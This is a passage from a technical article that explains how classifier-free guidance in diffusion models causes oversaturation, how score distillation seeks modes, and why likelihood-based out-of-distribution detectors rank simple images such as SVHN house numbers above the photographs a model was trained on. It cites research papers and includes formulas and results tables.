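Here x_t is the noisy image, e is the estimated noise and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 the sampler simply uses the estimate with the prompt. Above 1 it extrapolates beyond that estimate, away from the one without the prompt. (Some papers count from zero, so their scale is one lower.)

By Bayes' rule, p(x | c) / p(x) is proportional to p(c | x), the probability of the description given the image. Guidance is therefore meant to sample from a density proportional to

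p(x) × p(c | x)^w

whereas tempering the model's density p(x | c) by the same power would give

p(x)^w × p(c | x)^w

Dieleman (2022) explains in *Guidance* that guidance lowers the temperature of only the factor that depends on the prompt. He adds that tempering the whole density "invariably yields terrible results".

Suppose the prompt is "a fox", and a blank image has 1,000 times the density of a certain fox photograph when there is no prompt. Let p(c | x) be 0.001 for the blank image and 0.9 for the photograph. With the prompt and no guidance, the blank image is still 1.1 times as likely as the photograph. Tempering with a power of 4 increases this ratio to 1.5. Guidance with w = 4 makes the photograph about 650 million times as likely as the blank image, because it amplifies p(c | x) but not p(x), which is where the blank image benefits from its simplicity.

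### Why the result is not one tempered density

The sampler does not draw exactly from p(x) × p(c | x)^w, because it applies guidance to noisy images. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) explains that guidance reweights the noisy density at each noise level. This is the same mismatch as with score scaling, and Dieleman corrected his article to acknowledge it.

The difference can be large. For example, a single pixel value might have mean 0, with a variance of 1 with the prompt and 4 without it. At w = 4, the intended density is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.55. When the added noise has a variance of 1, the guided score pulls towards the mean 1.8 times as strongly as it should. A deterministic sampler that starts from very heavy noise produces samples with a standard deviation of 0.125.

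The guided estimates at a given noise level may not match any density. Ho and Salimans note that the outputs of an unconstrained network need not be the gradient of any function.

Recent theoretical work therefore tries to calculate what the sampler produces. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) does this for a deterministic sampler, and mentions colour oversaturation as a common side effect of w above 1. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution for a simplified case. It represents the images that fit a prompt as several Gaussian clusters, equally far from a common centre. It represents the unconditional model as a single Gaussian at that centre, because unconditional samples tend to be much worse than conditional ones in practice.

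In this model, guidance multiplies each cluster's variance and its distance from the centre by w. It also gives extra weight, up to a fixed limit, to images near the one the sampler generates from zero noise. Pfrommer and colleagues report both the exaggerated features and a limited concentration around the zero-noise image in large pretrained image models.

Their one-dimensional example has clusters at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1, and an unconditional Gaussian at 0 with the same variance. At w = 3, their formula puts the peaks of the guided distribution a little beyond −8 and 8, where the original density is about a millionth of its maximum. The example exaggerates the shift, since a Gaussian fitted to both clusters would have a variance of 10 instead of 1. Zero noise produces the sample at 0, midway between the clusters, where the original density is 1/45 of its maximum. So samples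 that concentrate around the zero-noise image aren't necessarily moving towards a mode either.

In *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024) found a similar result with a different unconditional model. Their data came from two Gaussians in 500 dimensions, and the unconditional density was their exact mixture. They calculated the scores exactly, so network errors could not affect the result. Strong guidance still moved the samples to regions that were less likely under the data distribution. They suggest that the same drift causes oversaturation in images, but they do not measure the likelihood of oversaturated images.

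### How strong guidance pushes pixels out of range

Imagen, a text-to-image system from Google, generates pixels on a scale from −1 to 1. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports that strong guidance pushed Imagen's estimates of the clean image outside this range. The training images never had such values, but during sampling each estimate helps determine the next noisy image, so the error feeds back into the network. The results looked unnatural and highly saturated, and sampling sometimes diverged.

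The clean estimate follows the same formula as the noise estimate. If a pixel's red value is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, a guidance scale of 7.5 gives

0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45

Static thresholding clips every value to the allowed range, so this pixel and a neighbour at 1.7 both become 1, and the difference between them disappears. Saharia and colleagues found that clipping was essential with strong guidance, because without it the sampler could produce blank images. Those blank images are failures of the sampling process, so they are not evidence that blank images have high density. Even with static thresholding, images became oversaturated and lost detail as guidance increased.

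Their remedy, dynamic thresholding, sets a limit s at each step to a certain percentile of the absolute pixel values. If s is above 1, it clips the image to the range from −s to s and then divides everything by s. With s = 2.45, the two red values become 1 and 0.69, so they still differ. A value that was already between −1 and 1, such as 0.5, shrinks to 0.20. Saharia and colleagues report much better photorealism, especially at very large guidance scales. Sadat and colleagues object that the method tends to remove detail and cannot be applied directly to models that work on compressed codes, which have no fixed pixel range.

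### Which part of the update adds saturation?

Sadat and colleagues look for the cause in the direction of the guidance update. Let D be the clean image that the network estimates with the prompt, and Δ the difference between D and the estimate without the prompt. Guidance adds (w − 1)Δ to D. They split Δ into a part parallel to D, which is a multiple of the image itself, and an orthogonal part. When the parallel part, Δ∥, points the same way as D, adding it gives

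D + (w − 1)Δ∥ = [1 + (w − 1) ‖Δ∥‖ / ‖D‖] D

If the parallel part is a tenth as long as D and w is 4, this multiplies every value by 1.3. Zero represents mid-grey, so colours become more vivid and contrast increases. In the paper's illustration, using only the parallel part made the picture more saturated but hardly improved it, while using only the orthogonal part improved it without oversaturation.

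Their method, adaptive projected guidance (APG), removes or weakens the parallel part, limits the size of each update, and subtracts a fraction of earlier updates, a step they call reverse momentum. They measured saturation, in the sense of vivid colour, as the average of the saturation channel in the HSV colour system, which compares a pixel's strongest and weakest colour channels. They measured contrast as the standard deviation of the pixel values after conversion to greyscale.

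| Model | Guidance scale | Saturation, ordinary guidance | Saturation, APG | Contrast, ordinary guidance | Contrast, APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| EDM2-XXL | 2 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A lower score is not better in itself, since a grey picture would score zero. But the distributions of colour values and saturation also moved closer to those of 100 real ImageNet photographs, and the peaks at the ends of the range shrank. Ordinary guidance therefore produces both vivid colours and extreme pixel values, the two meanings of saturation.

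Images made with APG still matched their descriptions about as well as those made with ordinary guidance. A classifier recognized the intended class in 96% of images with APG and 97% with ordinary guidance, and an automatic score of text-image agreement was 0.31 for both. The extra saturation therefore adds little or nothing to agreement with the prompt.

It is less clear how much of the saturation comes from the parallel part. For EDM2-S, the size limit and reverse momentum together reduced the saturation score from 0.46 to 0.37, and adding projection, which removes the parallel part, reduced it further to 0.33. Most of the reduction therefore happened without projection. Sadat and colleagues still credit projection, because removing it from the full method raised saturation more than removing either of the other two changes. The effects of the three changes evidently overlap, and there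 is no saturation score for projection alone.

Later work on *autoguidance* supports the explanation. Autoguidance extrapolates from a weaker version of a model towards a stronger one, instead of from no prompt towards a prompt. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports that its samples became oversaturated above a scale of about 2, and that the parallel part was 50–60% as long as the whole update. With a projection, the scale could rise to between 2.5 and 3 before the samples became oversaturated. Extrapolating between two estimates can therefore be enough to cause oversaturation, even when the estimates don't differ in whether they use a prompt.

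*Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency* (Song and Lai, 2025) instead attributes oversaturation to redundant low-frequency information, meaning broad areas of brightness and colour, which builds up from step to step. Its method detects the redundant information by how much these areas change between steps and gives it less weight. The two explanations may partly describe the same effect, because most of the variation in a photograph is in its low frequencies, so amplifying the whole image mainly amplifies those. *Guidance in the Frequency Domain Enables High-Fidelity Sampling at Low CFG Scales* (2025) treats the frequencies separately and found that adding APG's projection still made colours more realistic.

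Oversaturated guided images resemble the oversaturated images from energy-based models, which may also come from moving too far in a direction that first led towards photographs. But the energy-based models assigned those images higher density than photographs, whereas a guided image can be oversaturated without having high density under either of the models that guidance combines.

### Score distillation does look for modes

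*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used Imagen to create 3D objects from text without any 3D training data. The method starts with a random 3D scene, stored in a small neural network, and repeatedly renders it from random viewpoints. It adds noise to each rendered image and uses Imagen to estimate that noise given the prompt. The difference between the estimated and added noise shows how to change the image, and the method adjusts the scene accordingly. This takes 15,000 rounds per object.

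This method, score distillation sampling, minimizes a Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction to maximum-likelihood training. It averages over noisy copies of the generated image instead of over real images. For one image x, the divergence at a given noise level is

constant − average of log p_t(αx + σε) over random noise ε

where α and σ set the strengths of the image and the noise. The best image is the one whose noisy copies have the highest average log-density. Nothing in this objective rewards variety, and Poole and colleagues found that different random starts led to very similar objects.

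A mode of a noisy density can be a blend of several clean images. For instance, two equal clusters at −3 and 3, each with a variance of 1, merge into a single peak at 0 once the added noise has a variance of 8 or more. This could explain why score distillation tends to produce smooth images. Poole and colleagues first tried a more direct search, adjusting images to minimize the diffusion model's training loss, which is closely related to a bound on likelihood. They did not get realistic images, even when they changed the pixels directly.

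To counteract the smoothness, they set guidance to 100, or 101 on the scale used above, whereas image generators typically used 5 to 30. At this strength, score distillation seeks modes of roughly

p_t(x) × p_t(c | x)^101

so the prompt has far more influence than the density of the image itself. The results were often oversaturated as well as too smooth compared with ordinary samples. Dynamic thresholding helped somewhat for flat images but did not solve the problem for 3D scenes.

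Experiments on 2D images help separate the two causes because they remove complications such as camera position. *Adversarial Score Distillation* (2023) shows that score distillation gives overly smooth images at a guidance scale of 7.5 and oversaturated ones at 100. Ordinary sampling does not seek modes, but Sadat and colleagues found that it also produces oversaturated images when guidance is strong. Saturation thus increases with the guidance scale in both methods, while smoothness appears in score distillation at moderate guidance. *VividDreamer* (2024) also attributes oversaturation to the large guidance scale, but traces the smoothness to errors in how score distillation reconstructs an image in a single step. If so, some of the smoothness may not come from mode-seeking either.

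*ProlificDreamer* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a different objective, variational score distillation, which optimizes a distribution of 3D scenes so that their rendered images match the diffusion model's distribution. They prove that the best solution is a perfect match rather than a concentration on modes. Their method replaces the added noise in the update with an estimate from a second network, which they continually train on the current renderings. Score distillation sampling is the special case in which the distribution contains only one scene. On 2D images, variational score distillation gave realistic results at an ordinary guidance scale of 7.5, while score distillation sampling did poorly at both small and large scales.

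This suggests that very strong guidance was mainly compensating for the old objective. *Score Distillation via Reparametrized DDIM* (2024) gives another reason to use strong guidance, which is that it makes the updates less variable. But the comparison is not a clean test of mode-seeking. Wang and colleagues had the resources for at most four 3D scenes at a time, and they also applied the method to single scenes. For a single flat image, a perfect second network would recover the added noise exactly, and the two methods would be identical. Any improvement in that case must come from the network's imperfections or from other changes to the procedure.

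One could test this more cleanly by running score distillation on flat images with w = 1 and measuring their saturation. If the images were smooth but no more vivid than ordinary samples, mode-seeking alone would not explain the oversaturated look. Raising w step by step and computing each image's likelihood under the unguided model would then show whether saturation and likelihood ever rise together.

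## Why do photographs not lie at the mode?

A photograph contains many details that a model cannot predict, and each one lowers the photograph's likelihood. The most likely image contains no such details, but images with some of them are so much more numerous that together they account for nearly all the probability.

Suppose each of an image's 3,072 values independently takes its predicted value with probability 0.9. The most likely image matches every prediction, but its probability is only 0.9 to the power 3,072, or about 10^−141. Samples differ from the predictions in about 307 values on average, and nearly all differ in 250 to 360.

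### A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions

The same thing happens with densities. An example is a Gaussian over 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its mode is at the centre, and the log-density at a point x is ‖x‖²/2 lower than at the mode. The squared distance ‖x‖² is a sum of 3,072 independent squares, so it varies little relative to its size. Samples lie about 55.4 from the centre, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Their log-density is about 1,536 nats (units of the natural logarithm) below the mode's, with a standard deviation of about 39.

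The centre is therefore denser than a typical sample's location by a factor of about 10^667, but there is almost no space around it. The probability of a thin shell at distance r from the centre is proportional to

r^3071 × exp(−r²/2)

where the first factor comes from the shell's volume and the second from the density. Moving from 55.4 to half that distance multiplies the density by e^1152 but divides the volume by about e^2129. Fewer than one sample in a trillion lies within 50 of the centre. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate this with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image. Grey has the highest density, but the samples never resemble it.

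The formal definition of the typical set uses the entropy H, which is the average of −log p(x) over samples from the distribution. An image belongs to the typical set, for a chosen tolerance ε, if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

For the Gaussian, this becomes ½ |3,072 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around the centre. The definition excludes images whose density is either too high or too low.

Leaving out the centre is partly a convention. The smallest region that holds 99% of the Gaussian's probability is a ball with a radius of about 57, which includes the centre because the interior adds hardly any volume. A sample is extremely unlikely to fall near the centre, but the same is true of any other single point. An image near the mode is suspicious only if some other source would produce such images more often.

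### A comparison with translation

Nobody can search all possible images for the mode, but an exact search is feasible for some translation models. These predict a sentence word by word, and each added word can only lower the probability. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, could therefore abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, the most probable German translation was an empty sentence. BLEU, which measures agreement with human translations, was 2.1 with exact search and 30.3 with the usual approximate search. With a larger model, the empty sentence was still the most probable translation in 25.8% of cases. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) describes the problem as common.

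An empty translation resembles a blank image, but Stahlberg and Byrne trace empty translations to a bias towards short sentences. For a subset of the sentences, they fixed the length to that of the human translation. Exact search then scored 37.9 and approximate search 37.0, so the most probable translation of the right length was a good one. Images have a fixed size, so this bias cannot explain blank images.

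### Images that are too likely

If familiar images lie in a shell, a detector should also flag images whose density is too high. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) made this argument in *WAIC, but Why?* and tested it on Glow models trained on CIFAR-10. Glow's noise is a standard Gaussian, whose samples here lie near a shell of radius 55.4, so they mapped each image to its noise code and measured the code's distance from that shell.

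They also tried a score based on five Glow models trained from different random starts:

score(x) = mean of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models

The score, called WAIC after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, is low when the density the models give an image is low or varies widely between models. The table gives AUROC values with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images.

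| OOD images | Density under one model | Distance from the shell | Ensemble score |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.08 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.76 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Distance from the shell detects house numbers much better than density does, but it is worse than guessing for faces and ImageNet images, whose codes tended to lie closer to the shell than those of CIFAR-10 photographs. The average code length was between 42 and 54, depending on the dataset, so even the codes of familiar images were off the shell. A shell calculated for perfect Gaussian noise is therefore a poor reference for a real flow.

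Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the success of the ensemble score is harder to explain. When they fitted ten Gaussians to resampled Gaussian data, the score was highest at the centre, like the density. In theory it should therefore miss images that are too likely. It worked on house numbers because the likelihoods from the five models varied more for those images than for CIFAR-10.

Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this result. They trained five Glow models, and house numbers scored at least as high as CIFAR-10 photographs. Changing the optimizer or stopping training early made no difference. The perfect AUROC may therefore depend on some other detail of the training, and it is weak evidence that ensembles solve the problem.

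### The typicality test

Instead of calculating where the shell should be, Nalisnick and colleagues measure the likelihoods of familiar images. Their test works on a batch of M images, all from the same source:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training images. This is the estimate of the model's entropy.
2. From familiar images held back from training, draw 50 random batches of M images, with replacement. For each batch, average −log p(x) and record how far the result is from the entropy estimate, in either direction.
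3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these 50 differences.
4. Calculate the same difference for the new batch, and flag the batch if it exceeds the threshold.

The first step averages over training images, whereas the model's entropy is strictly an average over the model's own samples. The two averages are equal if the model matches the data exactly, but otherwise they can differ. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried using samples, which usually gave worse results. For a Glow trained on pictures of clothing, the sample-based version flagged no batches of letters even at 25 images per batch, whereas the version based on training images flagged them all. In practice, the test checks whether a batch is about as likely as the training data, not whether the model would generate it.

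The table shows the percentage of OOD batches that the test flagged. The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of familiar batches for the Glow models and 5% for PixelCNN.

| Model and training images | OOD images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
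| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, clothing | Letters | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Handwritten digits | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Larger batches help because averaging the log-likelihoods of M images divides the random variation by √M. Suppose the log-likelihoods of familiar and OOD images follow bell curves with the same spread and with means one standard deviation apart. A two-sided test with a 1% false-alarm rate would then detect about 6% of single OOD images, 72% of batches of 10 and 99% of batches of 25.

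An ordinary t-test, which compares the average log-likelihood of the batch with that of the training images, did nearly as well. With batches of two images, it flagged 44% of house-number batches for the CIFAR-10 model and 76% for the ImageNet model. The success therefore seems to come from checking for likelihoods that are too high as well as too low, which requires no theory of typical sets.

### Single images

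A detector often has to judge one image at a time. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tested this case by ranking images by how far their log-likelihoods were from the median for familiar images. The table compares PixelCNN++ AUROC values for this two-sided score and the usual one-sided score, which flags only low likelihoods.

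| Familiar images | OOD images | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The two-sided score corrects the reversed ranking of house numbers, but 0.69 is still far from reliable. It can also lose accuracy when the OOD images are less likely, because it also flags familiar images with unusually high likelihood. Accuracy fell for faces under the CIFAR-10 model, but not for CIFAR-10 photographs under the face model.

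The same reversal appears with a single multivariate Gaussian, so it does not require a deep network. When Wang and colleagues fitted one to CIFAR-10, its one-sided AUROC against house numbers was 0.02 and its two-sided AUROC was 0.76. They take this as support for the typical-set explanation, while critics attribute the reversal to errors in the estimated density.

### Different images with the same likelihood

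Larger batches cannot help if OOD images have the same average likelihood as familiar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues found this with a Glow trained on celebrity faces. The average log-likelihood of the OOD photographs was closer to the training average than that of new faces, so any threshold that flagged the photographs would also flag the new faces. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, even with 150 images per batch.

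The overlap depends on the model as well as the images. PixelCNN gave letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, which explains the last row of the first table of test results. But a VAE trained on the same clothing pictures separated the two so well that the test flagged 99% of letter batches with two images each. PixelCNN still contained some information that distinguished letters from clothing. A test that compared gradients of the log-likelihood, instead of its values, flagged 36% of letter batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, but it was much worse at detecting handwritten digits.

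*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) explains that a detector can miss unusual samples if it checks only the length of a flow's noise code. In five dimensions, a code with √5 in one position and zeros elsewhere is unusual but has exactly the expected length. The problem is much worse in 3,072 dimensions, where a code with 55.4 in one position and zeros elsewhere would pass, although a standard normal value practically never exceeds 10.

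One remedy is to keep the whole code. A flow is invertible in theory, but rounding errors make the computed inverse slightly inaccurate. Osada and colleagues expect larger errors for OOD images. They map an image to its code, shift the code by an amount that grows with its distance from the shell, and map the shifted code back to an image. The detection score is the difference between the original image and this reconstruction. On full-size ImageNet photographs, the average AUROC was above 0.95.

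Wang and colleagues instead look for patterns in the prediction errors. They use an autoregressive model to predict each value from the earlier ones, then divide each error by its usual size. If the model is good, the errors for familiar images are uncorrelated, like white noise. The errors for an unfamiliar image may still be correlated, so the test adds up the squared correlations between errors a fixed number of rows apart.

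The white-noise test can detect an image whose errors have the right total size but repeat regularly, which a test based on length would miss. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC for single images was 0.83 against house numbers and 0.97 against faces. It beat the two-sided likelihood score on five of six pairs of datasets.

Other researchers have replaced the likelihood with its gradient with respect to the image. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports that this score, called approximate mass, performs better on several benchmarks, despite criticism of the idea that datasets are typical rather than highly likely.

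### Do photographs form a thin shell?

The Gaussian's shell is thin because its 3,072 values vary independently, so their random differences largely cancel. The pixels of a photograph are not independent. Wang and colleagues know of proofs of this kind of concentration only for log-concave distributions, which have a single peak, and for stationary ergodic processes, whose statistics are the same everywhere. A uniform texture may nearly meet the second condition, but a collection of photographs meets neither. Guth and colleagues measured the log-probabilities of photographs and found that they vary far too widely for a thin shell.

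A wide spread of log-densities weakens the typicality test for single images. Suppose half the samples come from a 3,072-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and half from one with the same centre and standard deviation 0.5. The samples form two thin shells whose log-densities differ by about 2,129 nats. The average log-density is about halfway between them, where there are almost no samples. To accept both shells, the test must allow a distance of at least about 1,065 nats from the average, so it also accepts the points between the shells, which the distribution almost never produces.

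Nalisnick and colleagues' batch test does not depend on images lying in a thin shell, because the average log-likelihood of a large enough batch of independent draws from one source settles near a fixed value even if individual images vary widely. The definition of a typical set was originally for such long sequences of samples. For a single high-dimensional image, they treat the dimensions as the sequence, but that works only if the likelihood is a product of independent factors.

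A wide spread in density also does not mean that photographs lie at the mode. In the two-shell example, the mode is at the shells' common centre, where the log-density is about 1,536 nats higher than on the denser shell, yet samples almost never come near it. Guth and colleagues reason that opposite differences in volume must nearly balance the differences in density between photographs, since otherwise low-density photographs would not appear in a finite dataset. Simple photographs have high density, but there are far fewer of them than detailed ones. A plain grey image scored higher than any of the example photographs that Guth and colleagues show.

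## Why do house numbers outscore the photographs a model was trained on?

House numbers outscore photographs largely because they contain less detail for a model to predict. A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs fits the house numbers of SVHN worse than a model trained on house numbers does, but the house numbers are so much simpler that they still get a higher likelihood than the photographs. Researchers have explained this by low variance, low entropy and small compressed size, which are related but not the same. Variance is the weakest explanation of the three.

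### The original result

Nalisnick and colleagues reported the effect in 2018. They trained a Glow model, somewhat smaller than the original, on one set of images and then scored test images from another set. The table gives average scores in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely.

| Training images | Scored images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
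| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Clothing, test set | 2.958 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.833 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.262 |

House numbers score 1.075 bits per dimension better than test photographs, a factor of about 2^3,300 in density. Overfitting cannot explain this gap, since training and test photographs differ by less than 0.08 bits per dimension. A few outliers don't explain it either, because nearly the whole distribution of house-number likelihoods lies higher.

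A Glow model trained on celebrity faces also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to faces. Compared with the ImageNet images it was trained on, another Glow model gave much higher likelihoods to house numbers and slightly higher ones to CIFAR-10. PixelCNN and a VAE also scored SVHN, the house-number dataset, above CIFAR-10. The gap was present throughout Glow's training and hardly changed when Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five models.

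The effect disappears when the datasets are swapped: a Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than house numbers, as out-of-distribution detection requires. The models therefore give higher likelihoods to the simpler set of images, whether or not they were trained on it.

Newer models behave the same way. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 and obtained an AUROC of 0.105 against SVHN. After training on SVHN, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.980. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 also assigns higher likelihood to SVHN. The effect also occurs outside images. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), recordings of electrical brain activity became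 more likely as resampling made them smoother.

### How often is the ranking wrong?

Du and Mordatch compared how well their energy-based model, Glow and PixelCNN++ distinguish CIFAR-10 test photographs from five kinds of OOD images. The table gives the AUROC.

| OOD images | PixelCNN++ | Glow | Energy-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Textures | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
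| One flat colour | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 |
| Uniform noise | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Blends of CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

Glow's 0.24 is worse than guessing because a random house number has a higher likelihood than a random photograph 76% of the time. Reversing the score would raise 0.24 to 0.76, but it would also lower the perfect result on noise to 0.

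The exact figures depend on the training run. Serrà and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.083 against house numbers for both Glow and PixelCNN++, so the failure Du and Mordatch report is comparatively mild.

The energy-based model is clearly better on house numbers, but the noise images, which all three models detect perfectly, raise its average considerably. Without them, it averages 0.53, compared with 0.34 for PixelCNN++ and 0.28 for Glow. It still scores flat colours higher than photographs in 70% of pairs.

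Du and Mordatch suggest two reasons for the better scores but did not test either. Training raises the energy of the model's own samples, which should remove regions of low energy that contain no real images. The network also processes the whole image at once, whereas PixelCNN++ predicts pixels in sequence and a flow has to map one connected noise distribution onto separate groups of images. The first reason can only be partly right, because Nijkamp and colleagues found that this kind of training left oversaturated images with much lower energy than photographs. None of the five test sets contains such images.

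The paper's best support for the claim that likely images are textured is that Glow assigns a texture a higher likelihood than a photograph in 73% of pairs. But shrinking texture images can make them easier to predict, and Du and Mordatch did not measure how much detail theirs had left.

### Is the volume term to blame?

Nalisnick and colleagues examined the two terms of Glow's log-likelihood separately, the noise term log q(f(x)) and the volume term log |det J(x)|. The noise term was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, as it should be for images unlike the training data. But the volume term was clearly higher, by enough to give house numbers the higher total.

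The volume term also dominates the ranking within CIFAR-10. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the test photographs by their likelihood under Glow. Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term and 0.588 with the noise term.

Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether the volume term causes the problem by training a constant-volume Glow, whose additive coupling layers make that term the same for every image. This model still assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to photographs.

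The two results are compatible if both are caused by how well the layers predict pixels. An additive layer subtracts its prediction, so small errors place the image near the centre of the noise distribution and raise the noise term. An affine layer also multiplies the errors by a factor that depends on the image. If it enlarges small errors to about the size of typical noise, the noise term will be similar for simple and detailed images, and the advantage of simple images will come from the volume term instead.

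### The variance explanation

Nalisnick and colleagues also derived a formula for when one dataset should outscore another. It approximates the log-density around a point x₀ by a quadratic:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + g · (x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of the log-density at x₀ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Suppose the training distribution p* and another distribution q both have x₀ as their mean. When we average over either of them, the middle term disappears and the last depends only on the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each pixel value varies and how the values vary together. The difference between the two averages is

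average of log p over q − average of log p over p* ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

where Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal of a matrix. If the log-density curves downwards in every direction, a dataset that varies less should score higher.

For a constant-volume Glow, they simplified this by treating the pixel values as uncorrelated. With the measured variances of the two datasets, the advantage of SVHN over CIFAR-10 becomes

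(1 / 2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

where σ² is the variance of the flow's noise distribution. The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over all pixels, and the α values depend on the network's weights. Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts that SVHN will never score lower, whatever the weights. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. The same reasoning fits the results for ImageNet, which varies more than CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

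One test of this idea was to grey images by moving every pixel value towards 128, which lowers the variance but leaves the content recognizable. Greying raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. Complete greying produces a uniform grey image, to which the CIFAR-10 model gave 0.589 bits per dimension, far less than the 3.464 for photographs.

Bomatter and colleagues found a similar effect in their flow-matching model. Photographs with altered contrast usually had a higher likelihood than ordinary ones, giving an AUROC of 0.19 for detecting the altered photographs. Altering the colour saturation made little difference, with an AUROC of 0.57.

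However, greying an image both lowers its variance and makes its pixels easier to predict, because it shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels by the same factor as the overall spread. To separate the two effects, one has to change predictability while keeping the variance nearly constant.

Lu and colleagues added faint random noise to the SVHN house numbers. The variance of the pixel values rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below the 0.06262 of CIFAR-10's photographs. Yet the house numbers' likelihoods under Glow fell below those of the photographs, so variance in individual pixels cannot be the main explanation. (The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance of the noise, but the other figures fit only if this is its standard deviation, about 1.6 grey levels.)

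The simplified formula ignores the correlation between pixels, which can reverse the result, as an example with two pixels shows. Suppose each pixel has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, as neighbouring pixels in a photograph might. A Gaussian model fits these data exactly. Suppose other images have the same mean, but their two pixels vary independently with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that these images will score about 25 nats higher than the data, because they vary less. They actually score about 24 nats lower, because the model assigns low likelihood to images whose two pixels are not nearly equal.

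Lu and colleagues' experiment does not support their further claim that the whole quadratic approximation is too coarse. Their Glow had a volume term that varied between images, whereas the simplified formula covers only constant-volume flows. In the two-pixel example, the version with full covariance matrices gives exactly the right answer, and only the simplified version fails. The single Gaussian that Wang and colleagues fitted to CIFAR-10 has an exactly quadratic log-density, and it also ranked house numbers above photographs.

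### The entropy explanation

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an explanation that requires no approximation. For any image x from a distribution q, we can write

log p(x) = log q(x) − log [q(x) / p(x)]

Averaging both sides over images from q gives

average of log p = −H(q) − KL(q, p)

Here H(q) is the entropy of q, and KL(q, p), which is never negative, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the model p. A dataset can therefore score well because the model fits it, or because it has little entropy. House numbers outscore the training distribution p* on average whenever

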